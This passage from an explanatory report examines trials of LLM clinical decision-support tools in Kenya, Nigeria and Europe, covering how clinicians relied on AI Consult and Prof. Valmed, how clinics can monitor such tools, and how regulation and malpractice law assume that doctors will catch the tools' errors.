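| Own diagnosis first | Everett and colleagues, 43 physicians in this group | No seeded errors; scores on key decisions fell in 12 of 146 cases | Overall score rose from 75% to 82% | 688 seconds per case |
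| AI first | Everett and colleagues, 27 physicians in this group | No seeded errors | Overall score of 85%, against 75% unaided | 631 seconds per case |
| Forced pause | Not tested in these trials | Might help users who already know the warning sign | Delays its use | The length of the pause |
| Arguments for and against | Part of Everett and colleagues' system, not tested separately; Spitzer and colleagues' list is similar | The list format raised the risk of following it | No clear overall gain from the list | About 210 words to read |
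| Practice with errors and feedback | Quiz players improved, with no comparison group | Unknown for diagnosis | Could fall if trainees see too many errors | Training sessions |
| Declining uncertain cases | Invented example only | Removes some of it | Removes some of it too | The user works without advice |
| Follow-up questions for patients | Not varied in the two lay trials | Could prevent errors caused by missing symptoms | Could make it more specific | Several more messages |
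| Plain statement of uncertainty | Not varied in the two lay trials | Helps only if it appears mainly beside errors | Could lower trust in it | One sentence |
| Advice on when to seek care regardless | Not varied in the two lay trials | Could limit the harm from false reassurance | Could cause unnecessary visits | One or two sentences |

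## Checking the tool and its users in real care

Nearly all the trials described so far used prepared cases, for which researchers know the correct diagnosis and can make half of the advice wrong. In a clinic, wrong advice is rarer, and it comes without warning while other patients are waiting. The clinician also writes up the case herself, so the tool has only the information she thought to ask for and had time to type. The correct diagnosis may emerge weeks later at another hospital, or never, if the patient recovers without one. Researchers who test tools in real clinics therefore have to choose what counts as a correct diagnosis, and their results depend heavily on that choice.

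### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as interns. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the record each time the clinician finishes a section such as the history or the diagnosis. It then shows a green, yellow or red light to rate the clinician's work, unlike the light in the Lahore trial, which rated the tool's advice. A red light opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

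*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool read the notes from 5,666 of these visits and marked the errors. After a first month to get used to the tool, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

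UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* cautions that the unusually high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the improvement. The reviewers judged visits only from the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A fuller note can make the same diagnosis look better founded, so longer notes could create a false difference in error rates. Two physicians reviewing the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained a diagnostic error (Fleiss' kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance), though random disagreement of this kind tends to hide a real difference.

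Penda also telephoned patients after eight days, but about 60% never answered. Among those who did, 3.8% in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients whose medication the reviewers judged inappropriate were less likely to have sought care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medication (12.3%). A clinic that judged its care only by how many patients went elsewhere might therefore count prescribing needless antibiotics as good care.

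The lights gave useful information about diagnostic errors. Reviewers considered the diagnosis wrong or inadequate in 46% of visits where the final light for diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and still 21% where it was green. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour.

At first, clinicians often ignored the red lights. AI Consult also ran silently in the control group's visits, which let Penda count the warnings those clinicians would have received. Both groups initially ended between 35% and 40% of visits with a red light, and treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool in the first month. Penda then coached its clinicians and told them how they ranked against their colleagues, and the share of visits ending with a red light fell to 20% in the AI Consult group while staying at 40% in the other. But this share measures compliance with the tool,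 so a clinician who gave in to every red light, including the mistaken ones, would have a perfect score.

OpenAI funded the study, and the team consisted mainly of OpenAI and Penda staff.

### Better notes, similar patients

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes followed immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled patients from April to July 2025 and called them 3 and 14 days later. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

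Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were instead 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% CI 0.55 to 1.08). Neither result is evidence of a real difference. Some clinics contributed far more patients to one arm than to the other, which may explain the reversal. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI Consult arm and 401 to the control arm, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. If patients at Zimmerman were more likely to report a failure for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw comparison would have made AI Consult look worse.

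The adjusted estimate amounts to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers planned the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

The claim that AI Consult improved diagnosis is based on ratings by a panel of Kenyan family physicians, who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and ratings of the treatment plan improved by a similar amount. Longer notes could have influenced these ratings too. But the diagnoses may really have improved without any visible effect on failures, since many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician writes down. Penda's regular audits may also have left less to improve than elsewhere.

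The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice in 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these were responses to advice the panel considered good, even if every response to the 82 neutral or unsafe alerts was unjustified. When AI Consult raised a red alert, under-reliance was therefore a far more common problem than over-reliance. The review covered only red alerts, so it could not measure how often the tool stayed green when a clinician made a dangerous mistake.

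Fourteen patients in the AI Consult arm and 17 in the control arm died or were admitted to hospital. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations indicating that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in events this rare.

### A doctor who saw the same patient

Reviewers who read only the notes can't know what the clinician failed to ask. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, avoided this problem by having a physician examine every patient as well. The study ran in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, from January to May 2025. A community health worker with a three-year diploma saw each patient, wrote a plan, and revised it after receiving comments from an LLM. The physician then saw the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. After the test results came back, the physician rated the health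 worker's two plans without being told which was which.

The health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients and the diagnoses for 41%. They said the LLM had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the physicians found a missing diagnosis in 43% of both the original and the revised plans. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, and the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose.

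Three academic doctors read the notes for 59 patients whose plans the on-site physicians had rated as especially harmful or as greatly changed by the revision. They found errors in 16 percentage points fewer of the revised plans than of the originals. The on-site physicians found a drop of only four points for the same patients, which could be chance. The academics may have known more about long-term risks, particularly those of high blood pressure, which seems to account for much of the disagreement. Or the on-site physicians may have known from meeting the patients that the extra treatment would do little good. If the study had used only one kind of reviewer, its conclusion would have depended on which kind.

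The researchers also had GPT-5 compare each of the LLM's recommendations with the physician's own plan. Of the 3.8 changes the LLM recommended per patient, 2.0 would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's and 1.3 would have taken it further away. The table uses the published averages to show how often health workers followed each kind.

| Subject of the recommendation | Followed when it led towards the physician's plan | Followed when it led away from it |
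|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Instructions to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| **All** | **37%** | **34%** |

Abaluck and colleagues' conclusion that the health workers hardly filtered out unhelpful advice holds for laboratory tests, but not for prescriptions and instructions, where the workers were clearly selective. The totals do not show this selectivity because many of the helpful recommendations concerned the history and examination, which health workers seldom changed. The physician's plan is also an imperfect standard, since two competent doctors may treat the same patient differently.

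Laboratory results provided a check that didn't depend on opinion. After the LLM's comments, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and one of each was positive. They dropped 31 malaria tests, one of which was positive. In that case, the LLM had recommended confirming a positive test before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the malaria drug.

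Because their plans did not affect anyone's care, the health workers were under less pressure from patients than usual. Their patients were also often beyond their normal scope, and they said they would have referred 77% of them to a physician.

Researchers can also test symptom checkers on real patients. Knitza (2024) describes a randomised trial in which people newly presenting at three rheumatology centres used either Ada or Rheport, an online referral tool. Patients in such a trial enter their own symptoms, and a specialist can then diagnose them. But these patients have all already reached a specialist, so the trial leaves out people who wrongly stayed at home because of a symptom checker's advice.

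### Certified software and faster answers

European regulators have cleared an LLM called Prof. Valmed for use in medical diagnosis. In the ALLIANCE trial, 82 physicians from seven hospitals in two countries diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases, first unaided and then with either Prof. Valmed or conventional resources. According to a copy of the trial's registration at Syfrah, the conventional group could use anything except LLMs. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the share of cases in which the physician's leading diagnosis was right rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with conventional resources.

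Physicians could do just as well by looking things up as by using Prof. Valmed, but they took longer, averaging 206 seconds per case against 94 with the tool. Without a control group, the 11-point gain would have appeared to be due to the tool.

ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease* reports that Prof. Valmed alone was also right in 33.3% of cases and had the correct diagnosis among its first three in 47.6%. The physicians using it therefore scored the same as they would have by copying its first answer every time, although they may have been right about different cases. The tool could raise accuracy much further only if its advice improved or physicians got better at picking the correct diagnosis from its list.

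According to RheumNow, the physicians worked on case scenarios and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. So although the tool is certified, the trial is another vignette study. In a real clinic, the two minutes saved might improve the diagnosis if the doctor spent them examining the patient, but not if the doctor used them to see more patients.

### What a clinic should record

A clinic that adopts one of these tools can't assume that published results apply to it, because its patients, staff and version of the tool will differ from those studied. It can run a smaller check of its own. The most important part is to save, for each visit, the clinician's first opinion, entered before the tool's advice appears, along with the advice and the final decision. The clinic should save the exact text of the advice and the versions of the model and its instructions, because it may not be possible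 to reproduce the answer later.

Reviewers then examine the visits in which the clinician and the tool disagreed, including those in which the clinician changed nothing. Suppose a clinic finds 100 such disagreements in a month. Its clinicians switched to the tool's diagnosis in 40 of them, correctly in 28 and wrongly in 12. They kept their own diagnosis in the other 60 and were right in 35, while the tool was right in 25. Switching produced a net gain of 16 correct diagnoses. The clinicians missed 25 corrections and made 12 harmful changes, so under-reliance is the larger problem. Their RAIR, as defined earlier, is 53%, and their RSR is 74%.

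The clinic also needs to review a random sample of visits in which the clinician and the tool agreed, because both may have missed the same disease. Ideally, the reviewers would not know what the tool advised, and some of them would examine the patient. That is expensive, but a second clinician could examine a few patients a week, much as the physicians in Kano did.

Asking clinicians to report the tool's errors is a poor substitute. In Kano, health workers reported an error in 0.5% of visits, although more than half agreed in a final survey that the LLM had made errors. They had to write an explanation for each error they reported, which may have put them off. At Penda, clinicians rated only one in eight of AI Consult's responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were favourable.

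The true diagnosis often becomes known after the visit, so the clinic has to follow up. It can call patients after a few days and again after two weeks, and check return visits, hospital admissions, laboratory results and deaths. Repeated calls can reach many more patients. Penda's routine calls in the 2025 study reached 39% of patients, while research assistants in the randomised trial called again every day until they got an answer and lost contact with only about 1%. Patients who can't be reached matter particularly because some of them may be in hospital.

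A clinic can create a comparison group by running the tool silently for some clinicians or on some days, as Penda did. It can then see how often clinicians who don't see the advice reach the same wrong diagnosis, and how often they correct themselves.

The clinic has to repeat the check after every update, including changes to the prompt. Penda moved the thresholds for its red and yellow lights by rewriting the prompt, so AI Consult's behaviour could change substantially even when GPT-4o did not. Testing each new version on a saved set of past cases with firm diagnoses, including dangerous ones and some that the tool got wrong, would reveal many new faults before they affect patients. A second round of recording would show whether clinicians have adapted to the new version. A clinician who learned that the old version missed ectopic pregnancies may keep checking for those but not for the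 conditions the new version misses.

The way clinicians use a tool can change even if the tool stays the same. Among clinicians who could see AI Consult's lights, the share of visits in which the first light was red fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues think these clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid a red light, and only a review of the patients themselves would distinguish between the two explanations.

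### No serious miss in 300 cases

If reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen visits and find no serious missed diagnosis, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, each visit would have a 0.99 chance of containing no serious miss, so the chance that all 300 contained none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Higher rates would produce a clean sample less often. Statisticians use a shortcut called the "rule of three", in which the upper limit for the true rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by n when n cases contain no event.

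The last column applies each limit to 400,000 visits a year, which is Penda's annual total.

| Cases reviewed without a serious miss | True rate could be as high as | Serious misses a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 12,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 400 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But they hold only if reviewers notice every miss. If reviewers notice only half, the true rate could be as high as about 2% even when they find no misses in a sample of 300.

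Two reviews of AI Consult show how much a safety result can depend on the reviewers. In 2024, Penda's quality team checked 100 randomly chosen cases from an earlier version. One had too little documentation to judge, and the team rated none of the other 99 outputs as unsafe. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been up to 3%. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* then reported on 1,469 records from July to September that year. A panel of physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. If the true rate by the quality team's standard had also been 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would have been less than one in a thousand. Either the two groups applied different standards, or the tool or its cases had changed. A clinic should therefore write down what counts as a serious miss before the review starts and have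 someone from outside repeat part of it.

Comparing two versions of a tool takes many more cases than ruling out a high failure rate. Even in the simplest calculation, a clinic would need about 2,300 patients with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. The Kenyan trial aimed for 9,000 in all, partly because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Few clinics will collect that many cases between updates, so most will have to rely mostly on the saved cases and on the changes clinicians make, which are common enough to count. They will also have to investigate each serious miss individually.

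### What the rules assume about users

American and European law both rely on the user to catch a tool's errors. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when making decisions about a patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this condition in its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026. The exemption does not cover tools that patients use or software that analyses medical images.

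The condition makes sense for a tool that cites a guideline the doctor knows. It assumes that she has time to read the basis for a recommendation and knows enough to see when it doesn't support the recommendation. In the CORA study, the dermatology physicians could see the cited passages, but once a passage seemed to support the answer, they hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. An LLM's written reasons also may not be what produced its recommendation. A developer can meet the condition by displaying reasons and sources, but only a test with users can show whether this lets them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

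Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and remain aware of automation bias. These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act itself, which include triage of emergency patients, and the later one is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

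Requiring doctors to be aware of automation bias is a modest demand. In the Lahore group's first trial, flawed advice lowered scores even among physicians trained to check an LLM's output. A hospital could satisfy an inspector by showing its doctors a slide about automation bias, without learning how they respond to the tool's advice. Records of doctors' opinions before they see the advice, and of their final decisions, would be much better evidence that oversight works.

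Some tools face no such requirement. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so the research ethics committees and Penda itself provided most of the scrutiny.

### The legal risk of overruling a tool

Both sets of rules assume that doctors feel free to reject advice. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments that suggest rejecting it may carry a legal risk. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues gave mock jurors invented malpractice cases in which a radiologist reading a CT scan had missed either a brain bleed that left the patient with permanent damage or a lung cancer that proved fatal. When the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Jurors were less likely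 to side with the patient when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

These were simulated cases, and there are few real precedents. A real jury would also hear experts from both sides and deliberate at length. But a radiologist who knew of the result would have a reason to follow the AI's flags even when she thought them wrong. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans for bleeding, and ten of the patients have a bleed. A skilled radiologist might dismiss 85 of the 90 false alarms and one of the ten real bleeds. She would get little credit for sparing 85 patients further tests, but the patient whose bleed she missed could sue and cite the AI's warning. If she orders more tests for all 100, she avoids that risk, but her judgement adds nothing to the tool's output. Bernstein is concerned about this kind of defensive medicine, which costs money and worries patients.

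Monitoring could make a clinician even more cautious about overruling the AI. To check her judgement, a hospital needs a record of her first opinion, the AI's advice and her final decision, but a patient's lawyer might use the same record to show that she overruled a correct warning. Whether a court could demand such records depends on the country or state, and a hospital should find out before it starts collecting them.

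In the experiments, fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, so a hospital that has measured how often its tool raises false alarms could help doctors defend a reasonable decision to overrule it. Bettelheim adds that double-checking the AI's results seemed to reduce the legal risk, if doctors can find the time. The American Medical Association called in November for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws would help doctors who followed bad advice, but unless they also covered doctors who rejected advice for good reasons and turned out to be wrong, they would make following the tool even safer legally.
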